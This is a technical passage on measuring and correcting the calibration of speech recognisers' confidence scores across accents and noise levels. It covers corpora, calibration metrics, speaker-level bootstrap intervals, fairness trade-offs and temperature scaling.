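Accent is harder to isolate than noise because groups with different accents often also differ in microphones, topics, fluency, and whether they read aloud or talk freely. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that the best recognisers' word error rates rose from 2–3% on LibriSpeech to about 38% on its 57 speakers. However, 42% of those speakers had mild noise in their recordings, and the LibriSpeech speakers were reading audiobooks. Accent probably explains much of the rise, but the comparison cannot show how much.

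Matched sentences remove some of these differences. If two groups read the same sentences on the same type of phone in similar rooms, the tester can compare the same word in both accents. Suppose the recognizer averages 0.95 confidence on "fifteen" in both groups, but is right 95% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Vocabulary and topic cannot explain that gap, but fluency might, because people reading in a second language may hesitate more. A fixed text also leaves out the words and grammar particular to a dialect.

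Libri-Adapt has the same sentences in US, British and Indian English. The US version has 251 human speakers, but Mathur and colleagues produced the British and Indian versions with a speech synthesiser that offered only five or six voices. A recogniser fine-tuned on US speech had a word error rate of 11.4% on US speech and 29.5% on the Indian version. The difference reflects the synthetic voices as well as the accent. *Cross-domain Speech Recognition with Unsupervised Character-level Distribution Matching* (2021) notes that the accent recordings had not been fully released.

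Beck and colleagues instead recorded natural conversation under comparable conditions, with 156 speakers role-playing call-centre dialogues in 14 accents. Averaged over 12 recognisers, the word error rate ranged from 6.2% for Australian speakers to 14.8% for Singaporean speakers. The ranking depended on the recogniser. On Indian English, one version of Whisper had a word error rate of 33.0% and the next had 11.9%.

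Some differences between the groups remain. All 11 speakers with a Chinese accent were aged 18 to 30, nine of the ten British speakers were women, and most of the South African speakers had Zulu as their main native language. The choice of groups also matters. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) divides English speakers in three ways, including native versus non-native and standard versus non-standard American. Each division can hide differences among speakers in the same group.

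The main corpora suit different claims:

| Corpus | What varies | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| R-SPIN with added noise | Noise level, in steps of 1 dB | Effects of accent or real surroundings |
| Libri-Adapt | Microphone and three noises at 20 dB | Severe noise, or human British and Indian accents |
| CHiME-6 | Real noise and conversation | The effect of noise alone |
| Common Voice | Speaker, device and accent | Accent apart from recording conditions |
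| L2-ARCTIC | Six first languages | How much speakers of one first language differ, with only four of each |
| AfriSpeech-200 | 120 accents, clinical and general text | Reliable results for accents with few speakers |
| AppTek Call-Center Dialogues | 14 accents in similar conditions | Heavy noise or real customers |

Common Voice can provide evidence about accent only if the tester compares accents within it, which Jia and Van hamme's US-only test did not do. An overall result on AfriSpeech-200 also needs careful interpretation, because Nigerian accents make up 67% of the corpus.

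### Marking words right or wrong

To decide which words are right, a program aligns the recogniser's output with a human reference transcript. It looks for the alignment with the smallest edit distance, meaning the fewest substitutions, deletions and insertions:

| Reference | give | her | fifteen | milligrams | of | morphine | – | at | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | give | – | fifty | milligrams | of | more | fin | at | night |
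| Label | right | no score | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |

The output has four errors against eight reference words, so the word error rate is 50%. Five of the eight output words are right, so calibrated scores for words like these should average about 0.63. Several alignments can have the same edit distance. If the speaker says "no" once and the recogniser writes "no no", either word could be the insertion, and word timings can help decide which.

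Deletions such as the missing "her" have no score, so they do not affect calibration. This can make a recogniser look better as conditions get worse. Suppose a recogniser drops 20 of 100 words in heavy noise and gets 78 of the remaining 80 right. Its output words are 97.5% accurate, so scores averaging 0.975 would look well calibrated even though a fifth of the words are missing. The tester should report the deletion rate next to the calibration results for every noise level and accent.

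Spelling variants cause false errors. Beck and colleagues used US spelling in their transcripts for all accents, so a recogniser that writes "colour" for a British speaker is marked wrong unless the scoring program treats the two spellings as equal. Adding rules for matching equivalent forms lowered their word error rates by about 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points. False errors matter most for high confidence scores. If 1% of the words scored 0.99 are really wrong, another percentage point of false errors doubles the apparent error rate and makes well-calibrated scores look overconfident.

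Reference transcripts also contain mistakes. Beck and colleagues used a recogniser to flag the 10% of segments where it most clearly and confidently disagreed with the human transcript. About 40% of these had minor transcription problems. The annotators made their corrections without seeing the recogniser's output, so it could not influence them. Testers should therefore recheck a sample of high-confidence errors before attributing them to the recogniser.

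Removing invented transcripts can also make the results look better than they are. Huo and colleagues removed them based on signs such as a low average log-probability or a high no-speech probability, so their results apply only to a system that filters its output in the same way. A fairer report would give results with and without the filter, and the share of recordings it removed at each noise level.

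### How many speakers and labels are needed

Adding speakers usually helps more than adding words from each speaker, because errors by the same person tend to be similar. If each speaker contributes m words and the correlation between errors from the same speaker is ρ, then n words in total are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent words. With a correlation of 0.02, 10,000 words from 10 speakers are equivalent to about 480 independent words, while 10,000 words from 100 speakers are equivalent to about 3,360. At 90% accuracy, using 100 speakers instead of 10 reduces the margin of error from about 2.7 to 1.0 percentage points.

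With a within-speaker correlation of 0.02, 10 speakers can never provide the equivalent of more than 500 independent words, however long they talk. To reach the equivalent of 2,000 with 100 words per speaker, a tester would need about 60 speakers for each accent. The value of 0.02 is only an illustration, and a small pilot should measure the real correlation. By this standard, the four speakers per first language in L2-ARCTIC and the 10 to 16 per accent in Beck and colleagues' corpus are too few for precise claims about a single accent.

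Predictions can replace some of the labels. Prediction-powered inference averages a predicted error rate over many unlabelled recordings, then corrects it with a few labelled ones:

estimate = average prediction on unlabelled recordings + average of (actual − predicted) on labelled recordings

If the predicted word error rate averages 30%, but the error rate on the labelled recordings is 6 percentage points higher than predicted, the estimate is 36%. If the labelled recordings are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased even when the predictor is poor, though a better predictor makes it more precise.

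Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, tested this on 15,378 recordings of Yoruba-accented English from AfriSpeech-200. They randomly drew 50 to 1,000 recordings as the labelled sample and repeated this 250 times. Their version also used the labelled recordings to improve the predictions, based on features such as duration and speaking rate. With 100 labels, it was as precise as having 11.3% more, and with 1,000 labels, 15.0% more. Across all sample sizes and methods, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 98% of cases.

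The saving is modest, since 1,000 labels were as useful as about 1,150 would otherwise have been. It applies to estimating the average error rate of a known collection. Vadlamani and colleagues sampled by recording, not by speaker, so their intervals do not show how well the estimate would hold for new Yoruba speakers.

The same formula can use confidence scores as predictions of accuracy. If confidence averages 0.92 on unlabelled words, and accuracy on labelled words is 7 percentage points below their average confidence, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The 7-point correction is the average overconfidence, and measuring it requires labelled words.

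## Measuring calibration overall and for each accent

Once every word in a test set has a confidence score and a right-or-wrong label, a tester can compare how confident the recogniser was with how often it was right. The usual method sorts words with similar scores into bins and makes the comparison in each bin. Suppose a test gives these results for 1,000 words:

| Confidence | Words | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
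|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 60 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.86 on average | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | +0.06 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Here the bin at 0.50 is on the diagonal, and the other two are below it, which means overconfidence. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many words are in each bin, so testers often add a bar chart of the bin sizes.

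### Measures of calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign and weighting each bin by its number of words n_b out of N:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

For the 1,000 words, this gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. The signed gap is average confidence minus overall accuracy, here 0.86 − 0.80 = +0.06. A positive value means overconfidence.

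The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each word's confidence c and its outcome z, which is 1 for a right word and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

A correct word scored 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the sum, but a wrong one adds 0.9025. The averages for the three bins are 0.0925, 0.22 and 0.25, and the overall Brier score is 0.147, where lower is better. Very little of this comes from miscalibration. Changing the confidence scores to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 would calibrate them perfectly but lower the Brier score only to 0.142. The rest remains because the confidence scores do not separate correct words from wrong ones within a bin.

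Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) compares the scores with a constant. With a as the overall accuracy, it is:

NCE = (H_base − H_scores) / H_base

H_base = −[a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a)]

H_scores = −(1/N) × Σ_i [z_i log c_i + (1 − z_i) log(1 − c_i)]

H_base is the average penalty from giving every word the score a, which is 0.80 here, and H_scores is the average penalty from the actual scores. For the 1,000 words, H_base is 0.500 and H_scores is 0.468 with natural logarithms, so NCE is 0.064. The scores are only slightly more informative than giving every word 0.80. Perfect calibration would raise NCE to 0.105. Huo and colleagues measured an NCE of 0.064 and an ECE of 0.086 for Whisper's token scores in heavy noise (−18 to −5 dB).

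NCE penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong word adds 3.0 to the sum in H_scores if its confidence is 0.95 and 6.9 if it is 0.999, and this penalty has no upper limit. The same word adds at most 1 to the Brier sum. A few very confident errors can therefore push NCE below zero.

### Measures of discrimination

The area under the ROC curve is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong word, in which the right word has the higher score. Ties count as half. The 1,000 words form 800 × 200 = 160,000 such pairs. The right word scores higher in 86,100 and ties in 53,800, so the area is 0.71.

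The precision-recall curve depends on what the tester is looking for. If the aim is to find errors, recall is the share of errors that a threshold catches, and precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong. Flagging only the words scored 0.50 catches 25% of the errors with a precision of 50%. Also flagging those scored 0.80 catches 70% of the errors with a precision of 35%. The area under this curve is 0.34, compared with 0.20 for random flagging.

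If the tester uses the same scores to find correct words instead, the area is 0.88, compared with 0.80 for random selection. A high area may therefore mean only that most words are correct. Jia and Van hamme report an area of 0.996 for softmax confidence on audiobooks, but the recogniser got nearly every word right, so that figure is almost no use for judging how well the scores find errors.

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong words accepted equals the share of right words rejected. Accepting only words scored 0.95 lets through 30% of the wrong words and rejects 32.5% of the right ones, so the equal error rate is about 32%. Huo and colleagues found a rate of about 25% for Whisper's tokens, so even in mild noise its softmax confidence separated right tokens from wrong ones only moderately well.

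| Measure | Value for the 1,000 words | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | +0.06 | Are the scores too high or too low on average? |
| ECE | 0.06 | How far are scores from accuracy for a typical word? |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.10 | How large is the gap in the worst bin? |
| Brier score | 0.147 | How close are scores to the outcomes, word by word? |
| NCE | 0.064 | Are the scores better than a constant? |
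| Area under ROC curve | 0.71 | How often does a right word outscore a wrong one? |
| Area under precision-recall curve, for errors | 0.34 | How many false alarms come with the errors found? |
| Equal error rate | about 0.32 | How common are both kinds of mistake when they are equally common? |

A correction to the confidence scores that keeps words ranked in the same order can change every calibration measure but none of the discrimination measures. A tester who reports only discrimination can therefore miss a large improvement in calibration, and one who reports only calibration can miss that discrimination hasn't improved.

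### How the numbers mislead

ECE does not show the direction of the error. If the words in the example had scored 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50, ECE would still be 0.06, but the signed gap would be −0.06. An editor would then check too many words instead of too few. Huo and colleagues had this problem with Whisper, so they also tabulated accuracy by score and noise level, which showed that Whisper was overconfident in heavy noise.

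ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose 500 words score 0.85 and are 95% right, and another 500 score 0.75 and are 65% right. With separate bins, ECE is 0.10. With one bin from 0.7 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so ECE is 0. Bins with very few words can instead inflate ECE. If ten words score 0.90 and the scores are perfectly calibrated, the observed accuracy will still differ from 0.90 by about 0.07 on average, by chance alone. Maximum calibration error is even more sensitive, because chance error in a single small bin can determine it.

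Huo and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, while Jia and Van hamme used adaptive bins, whose number and boundaries depend on the data. The two methods could give different ECEs for the same scores, so a difference between the papers' ECE figures may be partly due to the binning.

ECE can also hide poor calibration on hard words, because most words are easy. Suppose 9,500 words score 0.99 and are 99% right, while 500 score 0.90 and are only 50% right. ECE is just 0.02, although the second group's scores are too high by 0.40. On audiobooks, Jia and Van hamme's word scores had a low ECE but a maximum calibration error of 17.91%. They emphasise the maximum because a small set of badly calibrated scores can do a lot of harm. The maximum is useful if the worst bin contains enough words to give a reliable estimate.

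NCE changes with the recogniser's accuracy, even when each score stays equally reliable. Suppose easier recordings move words into the top bin of the first example, so that 900 now score 0.95, 80 score 0.80 and 20 score 0.50, with the same accuracy in each bin as before. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 87.6% and ECE falls from 0.060 to 0.053, but NCE drops from 0.064 to just below zero. It drops because the constant is now harder to beat, since giving every word 0.876 is already a good guess.

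Two sets of word scores can have similar NCE but very different ECE. In Jia and Van hamme's tests, a transducer's scores on audiobooks had an NCE of 0.179 and an ECE of 2.57%, while an encoder-decoder's scores on dinner party conversations had an NCE of 0.189 and an ECE of 10.79%. NCE is therefore safest for comparing sets of scores for the same transcripts.

Comparing measures can also expose mistakes. Jia and Van hamme report an ECE of 95.07% for token scores and 2.54% for word scores from a recogniser fine-tuned on noisy speech. These two figures are unlikely to both be right, because the word scores are averages of the token scores. An ECE of 95% would require scores near zero for tokens that were nearly all correct, which suggests an error in processing the token scores.

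Finally, readers need to know which data the developers used to fit the scores. Jia and Van hamme trained a small confidence estimator on audiobooks, and its word scores had an ECE of 18.62% on Common Voice. When they trained it on 20,000 Common Voice recordings instead, the ECE fell to 2.27%. Only the higher figure measures calibration on unfamiliar speech, while the lower one shows what a team can achieve after collecting and labelling recordings of the new kind.

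### Why intervals must resample speakers

A calibration score needs a confidence interval, especially when a test has few speakers for each accent. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, in which the tester draws a new sample from the test data with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This method assumes that the items drawn are independent, so it doesn't work for individual words when several come from the same speaker.

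Suppose ten speakers each contribute 1,000 words. Eight have a signed gap of 0.02, and two, whose pronunciation the recogniser handles badly, have a gap of 0.20. The average is 0.056. Resampling words gives an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.06, because there are 10,000 words. Resampling speakers, and keeping all the words of each speaker drawn, gives about 0.02 to 0.11. The wider interval correctly reflects the uncertainty, because another ten people might include no such speakers or five.

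Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured how correlation between utterances affects confidence intervals for differences in word error rate. They simulated two recognisers on 3,000 utterances of 100 words each, with true error rates of 10.0% and 9.5%. When utterances were independent, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference 94.1% of the time. When utterances came in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.4, this fell to 41.2%, and even a correlation of 0.05 lowered it to 78.1%. Resampling whole blocks kept the figure between 94% and 96% in every case.

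They also compared two real recognisers on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. The standard error of the difference rose from 0.067 to 0.153 percentage points when they resampled blocks instead of individual utterances. Each block contained one speaker's utterances from one meeting. Some AMI sessions consist of four meetings, so if the same people attended all four, even the larger standard error may be too small.

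The method also works for calibration, with the gap or ECE recalculated for each new sample of speakers. To compare scores before and after a correction, the tester should use the same sampled speakers for both. The signed gap is easier to interpret than ECE here. ECE cannot be negative and random variation inflates it, so its interval will usually exclude zero even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. If a corpus has no speaker labels, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes how to estimate the blocks from the data before resampling them.

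Many evaluations by accent still resample utterances rather than speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) does this to compute intervals for word error rates on Common Voice. For Indian accents, it reports a rate of 18.99% for the largest version of Whisper, with an interval from 9.46% to 43.53%, and attributes the width to episodes of invented text. The medium version's interval ran only from 11.75% to 14.59%. Resampling speakers could widen both intervals.

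### Why pooled figures fail for accents

Suppose a test set has the same number of words in each of two accents, and the recogniser gives every word a confidence score of 0.90. It is right 97% of the time for one accent and 83% for the other. Overall accuracy is 90%, so the pooled ECE is 0. Yet the scores are 0.07 too low for the first accent and 0.07 too high for the second. A correction based only on the score cannot fix this, because it would give every word in both accents the same new value.

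The problem is harder to notice when one group is small. If an accent makes up 5% of the words and its scores are too high by 0.20, it can add at most 0.01 to the pooled ECE. A company could therefore report good overall calibration even though its scores are unreliable for customers with that accent.

Pooling accents can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose every word in one accent scores 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, while every word in another scores 0.75 and is right 75% of the time. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both accents. If each accent has the same number of words, the pooled area under the ROC curve is 0.70, but within each accent it is 0.50, no better than chance. These scores would not help an editor correct one person's dictation, because every word in the transcript would have the same score.

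Testers should calculate calibration measures separately for each accent, and report the number of speakers and the accuracy for each. An average that weights all accents equally stops the largest group from dominating, but it can still hide a bad result for one accent.

### Calibration and equal error rates

A team might also want the scores to cause the same share of mistakes for every accent. Suppose calibrated scores take only two values, 0.95 and 0.55, and an editor checks every word below 0.90. Each accent has 1,000 words:

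| | Accent A | Accent B |
|---|---|---|
| Words scored 0.95 | 900 (855 right) | 600 (570 right) |
| Words scored 0.55 | 100 (55 right) | 400 (220 right) |
| Accuracy | 91% | 79% |
| Right words checked needlessly | 6% | 28% |
| Errors missed | 50% | 14% |

Although the scores mean the same thing in both accents, speakers with accent B have their correct words questioned more than four times as often as speakers with accent A. A larger share of the recognition errors for accent A stays in the transcript.

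Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this conflict extends beyond the example. Their work was prompted in part by a dispute over scores that predict whether criminal defendants will be arrested again. Critics had shown that one tool's errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, and others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

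Applied to speech recognition, the theorem concerns three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each accent, the average score of correct words is the same in every accent, and so is the average score of incorrect words. All three can hold only if the recogniser is equally accurate for every accent or the scores separate correct from incorrect words perfectly.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let a be the accuracy for an accent, x the average score of its right words and y the average score of its wrong words. Calibration makes the average score equal to the accuracy:

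a × x + (1 − a) × y = a

This rearranges to y = a × (1 − x + y). If two accents have the same x and y but different values of a, the equation can hold for both only if y = 0 and x = 1. Every right word must then score 1 and every wrong word 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the three conditions even approximately requires nearly equal accuracy or nearly perfect scores.

Calibrated scores therefore cannot give accents of different accuracy the same error rates at every threshold unless the scores are perfect, though the rates might happen to match at one threshold. Accuracy often differs a lot between accents. On L2-ARCTIC, the corpus of non-native English, Sayed and colleagues found that the word error rate of their CTC model ranged from 2.4% for native speakers of Hindi to 18.1% for native speakers of Vietnamese.

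Calibration within every accent is possible on its own, so the theorem does not justify scores that are miscalibrated for one accent. It is also the better goal when people read the score as a probability, because a doctor who sees 0.90 should be able to rely on it whoever is speaking. A team that decides unequal checking or unequal missed errors do more harm can set different thresholds for different accents and leave the scores unchanged. Making the recogniser more accurate for the accents it handles worst reduces the conflict.

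### What researchers have measured by group

In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), Lin, Tsai and colleagues reviewed more than 400 studies of bias and fairness in speech systems. They found that researchers most often report a performance figure for each group, such as the word error rate. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), for example, reports the word error rate for each of 26 accents, the average over accents, and the gap between the best and worst.

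The survey also has a category for calibration and decision thresholds, which includes speaker verification and the detection of voice disorders, depression and anxiety, but not speech recognition. No published study appears to measure a recogniser's calibration separately for each accent, so the claim that confidence scores are less reliable for unfamiliar accents is based largely on indirect evidence.

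Lin and colleagues see a consistent pattern across the tasks researchers have studied, in which a system can rank cases well for a group and still give that group misleading scores. For voice disorders, calibration differed by sex and age, and fitting a separate correction for each group substantially reduced the differences.

The closest evidence on accents comes from speaker verification, where a system decides whether two recordings are of the same person. Estevez and Ferrer (2022), in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, tested systems on YouTube recordings of 159 men from nine countries speaking English. They calculated a loss based on cross-entropy, then recalculated it after the best simple rescaling of the scores for each accent. The reduction is the part of the loss due to poor calibration, and the remainder reflects how well the scores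 separate recordings of the same person from recordings of different people.

Discrimination was fairly similar across accents, but compared with US and UK speakers, calibration was much worse for speakers from France, Italy, Spain and India. For these speakers, the systems too often judged two different people to be the same person. German and Canadian speakers were also rare in the training data, but their results were close to those of US and UK speakers, so scarcity does not fully explain the difference. Estevez and Ferrer suggest that German and Canadian accents share more sounds with the common ones.

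Estevez and Ferrer gave each nationality equal weight when training the final scoring stage, which removed most of the miscalibration without hurting the common accents. But when they left Indian speakers out of that training, the benefit for those speakers disappeared.

These results make it plausible, but cannot establish, that speech recognisers have the same problem. Recognising a voice is a different task from recognising words, and each accent had only 17 to 19 speakers. The networks that turned recordings into speaker profiles were also trained on the test speakers, though the scoring stage was not.

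Some studies report a recogniser's confidence without measuring its calibration. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Non-Native Child Speech for Language Learning Applications* (2023) found that a recogniser's average confidence in most speech sounds was similar for native and non-native children speaking Dutch. The recogniser could have been equally accurate for both groups, or overconfident for the non-native children. Telling which would require its accuracy on the same sounds for each group.

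### Using confidence models to find badly served groups

Testing by accent requires accent labels, which a company may not have or may not be allowed to collect. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models*, used demographic labels in training but not afterwards. They trained a confidence model to predict whether a recogniser had transcribed an utterance perfectly, using the recogniser's output probabilities and internal values, along with features such as speaking rate. A separate program searched the labelled data for combinations of characteristics with unusually poor results, such as women speaking for more than ten seconds. The researchers then fine-tuned the confidence model to assign new utterances to these groups, or to none.

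On audiobooks, with the two worst groups as targets, the fine-tuned model misclassified 16% of utterances, compared with 32% for the same network without the confidence training. With five groups, the error rates were 31% and 42%. Learning to predict errors therefore helped the model recognise difficult groups, although a simple method that copied the labels of similar utterances did almost as well with two groups, misclassifying 18%.

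This does not yet show that the method can find badly served accents. The only groups that Koudounas and colleagues name come from a test of spoken commands and are made up of short requests, such as ones about heating, rather than recordings that share an accent. The method is also designed to find low accuracy, not miscalibration. A group can have accurate transcripts and badly calibrated confidence scores, or the reverse, so a team would still need to label some recordings from each group it finds and compare confidence with accuracy.

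## Rescaling the scores of a finished recogniser

When a recogniser's confidence scores don't match its accuracy, the easiest fix is to adjust the scores without retraining the recogniser. This requires some labelled recordings and a rule that turns each old score into a new one. Some rules take less than a second to fit, but it is hard to find one that still works when the recording conditions change.

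### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(y) = exp(s_y / T) / Σ_v exp(s_v / T)

At T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give the top token a probability of 0.87. Dividing the scores by T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.67. A temperature below 1 raises the probability, to 0.98 at T = 0.5.

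Guo and colleagues, who proposed the method for calibration, choose T by minimising cross-entropy on held-out data while keeping the network fixed. Suppose 100 held-out tokens all have raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the reference transcript contains the top-ranked token 67 times, the second 24 times and the third nine times. The average loss is 0.98 at T = 1, 0.83 at T = 2 and 0.85 at T = 3. The best T is therefore close to 2, where the top token's probability matches its accuracy. The search takes a fraction of a second because T is the only number to find. For a 110-layer image classifier with 100 classes, the method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%.

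Recognisers add a complication, because each token's probability may depend on the tokens before it. A team can supply the correct earlier tokens from the reference transcript, but then the fit ignores what happens after a mistake. It can instead let the recogniser transcribe freely and fit the temperature to the right-or-wrong labels. Oneață and colleagues did this for whole words. They applied a temperature, combined the token scores into a word score s, and converted that into a probability with a logistic function:

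P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × s + β)))

They fitted T, α and β together on labelled TED talks and tested the correction on other TED talks. The recogniser had been trained on audiobooks, so only the correction had been fitted to talks. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors rose from 0.400 to 0.409 when the word score was a sum of log-probabilities, and from 0.350 to 0.422 when it was based on entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary.

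These gains in discrimination came from the temperature, since α and β don't change how the words are ranked. A temperature can change the ranking because it affects tokens with many rivals more. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.75 and a single rival at 0.25, while another has 0.80 and twenty rivals at 0.01 each. At T = 2 the first falls to 0.63 and the second to 0.31, which reverses their order.

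### When the temperature changes the transcript

Dividing all the raw scores by T never changes which one is largest. A recogniser that works alone and always takes the most probable token therefore writes the same transcript at every temperature. This no longer holds when the search also uses an external language model. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) describes one of the most popular ways to add one, called shallow fusion, which ranks transcripts by a weighted sum:

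total = log p(recogniser) + λ × log p(language model)

Suppose the recogniser gives "fifteen" a raw score of 4, "fifty" 2 and "sixteen" 0. The language model has mostly seen prescriptions for fifty milligrams, and its weight λ is 0.5. "Sixteen" is never in contention, and the other two compare as follows:

| | "fifteen" | "fifty" |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's raw score | 4 | 2 |
| Language model's probability | 0.02 | 0.40 |
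| Total at T = 1 | −2.10 | −2.60 |
| Total at T = 2 | −2.36 | −1.87 |

Raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 changes the system's output from "fifteen" to "fifty". It halves the recogniser's score margin for "fifteen" from 2 to 1, while the language model's weighted margin for "fifty" stays at 1.5. For a choice between tokens at one step, setting T to 2 has the same effect as doubling λ.

Rescaling the scores can help if the recogniser was overconfident. Lee and Chang argue that overconfidence harms decoding because the search combines probabilities from separately trained networks, so an overconfident network can outweigh a more reliable one. They report that a calibration function fitted to reduce overconfidence can also improve beam search. A follow-up, *Proper Error Estimation and Calibration for Attention-Based Encoder-Decoder Models* (2024), argues that measuring calibration token by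 token is unsuitable for speech recognition, and proposes measuring and correcting it over whole sequences.

Better calibration does not guarantee better text. Changing the temperature can change the output of beam search even without an external language model, because it lowers some tokens' probabilities more than others. In machine translation, *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that a fixed temperature worsened the translations of five of six models. The fixed temperature reduced ECE about as much as the paper's more elaborate correction, which improved the translations in almost all cases. Developers can tune the temperature for accuracy alone. In *Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition on Voice Search* (2017), a Mandarin recogniser performed best at T = 2.

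A team that only wants better confidence scores can avoid the problem by transcribing with the original scores and applying the temperature afterwards, as Oneață and colleagues did. If it uses the temperature during the search, it should retune λ and measure the word error rate again.

### Mapping old scores to new ones

Temperature scaling needs the raw scores of all the tokens, which a closed service may not provide. A team that receives only a word score can still map it to a new value. *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition* (Yu, Li and Deng, 2011) presents corrections for people who cannot see inside the recogniser. The corrections use the original score and how often each word occurs in the application, since a score of 0.9 may mean something different for "yes" than for a rare surname. They improved normalised cross-entropy (NCE) and the equal error rate on a variety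 of tasks.

Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. In the earlier example of 1,000 words, it would change 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.70, because words with those scores were right 90% and 70% of the time. Every word in a bin gets the same new score, so the ranking within the bin is lost. Words with nearly equal scores on either side of a bin boundary can also get very different new scores.

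A piecewise-linear mapping joins the same points with straight lines instead. A word scored 0.87 lies just under halfway between 0.80 and 0.95, so its new score is 0.79. If the line always rises, the ranking stays the same.

Isotonic regression chooses the bins and their new values together, so that a higher old score never gets a lower new one. Suppose words scored 0.60 are right 70% of the time, and an equal number scored 0.65 are right 64% of the time. The difference is probably due to chance, and isotonic regression would give both groups 0.67.

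More flexible methods can calibrate worse than a single temperature. For the 110-layer classifier, Guo and colleagues reduced ECE to 1.3% with a single temperature, 2.7% with histogram binning and 5.0% with isotonic regression. Their most flexible method, which used a matrix to mix the raw scores of all the classes, raised ECE to 25.5% because it had too many parameters for the held-out data. For Whisper's 51,865 tokens, such a matrix would have about 2.7 billion entries.

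### Entropy scores that need no training

Softmax confidence ignores how the rest of the probability is divided. In *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, Laptev and Ginsburg used the whole distribution instead. Their recommended score is based on Tsallis entropy, a variant of ordinary entropy with an adjustable exponent α:

H = (Σ_v p_v^α − 1) / (1 − α)

A token's confidence is exp(−H), adjusted slightly so that it runs from 0 to 1, where H is the Tsallis entropy of the token's softmax distribution. This entropy raises each probability to the power α, and setting α to 1/3 makes small probabilities count for much more (0.001 becomes 0.1). Suppose a token has a softmax confidence of 0.99. Its new score is 0.73 if the remaining 0.01 belongs to one rival, but 0.22 if ten rivals share it equally. A word gets the lowest score of any of its tokens.

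Laptev and Ginsburg tested this on a CTC model and a transducer, both trained on audiobooks. For detecting errors in the CTC model's output on the harder audiobook test set, the score had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.47, compared with 0.32 for the product of the softmax confidences. The score needs no labelled data and takes about as long to compute as softmax confidence.

They also added recorded noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB, and found that error detection improved as the noise increased. They conclude that the recognisers were less certain than usual about the additional errors. But some of the improvement is automatic, because even random flagging gets a larger area under the curve when more words are wrong. For the CTC model at 0 dB, ordinary entropy worked better than the recommended score. The tests did not include noise as severe as that in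 which Huo and colleagues found Whisper badly overconfident.

In a final test, Laptev and Ginsburg used recordings that contained only noise, so every word the recogniser produced was wrong. They chose thresholds that would reject about 5% of the correct words in the harder audiobooks. For the CTC model, the recommended score filtered out 37.7% of the false words, ordinary entropy 40.5% and softmax confidence 36.8%. Entropy therefore gave that model only a small advantage on pure noise, and about 60% of the false words were still accepted.

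The recommended score is also a poor estimate of the probability that a word is correct. For the transducer on the harder audiobooks, its ECE was 29% and its NCE −2.22, because it gave many correct words low scores. A version with a different normalisation ranked the words identically and had an ECE of 2.9%, but its NCE was still negative. A team can use either version to find doubtful words, but it needs labelled data to fit a mapping from scores to probabilities.

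### Why one mapping fails when conditions change

Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to fit a correction comes from the same distribution as the test data. Noise breaks that assumption. Suppose words scored 0.90 are right 93% of the time in a quiet office and 60% of the time next to a ventilator. A correction fitted in the office raises 0.90 to 0.93, which slightly worsens the overconfidence next to the ventilator.

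Adding noisy recordings to the fitting data does not solve the problem, just as one mapping could not suit both accents in the earlier example. If half the words come from each place, the mapping changes a raw score of 0.90 to about 0.77, which is about 0.17 too low in the office and 0.17 too high next to the ventilator. A single temperature has the same limitation, since it gives tokens with identical raw scores the same probability wherever they were spoken.

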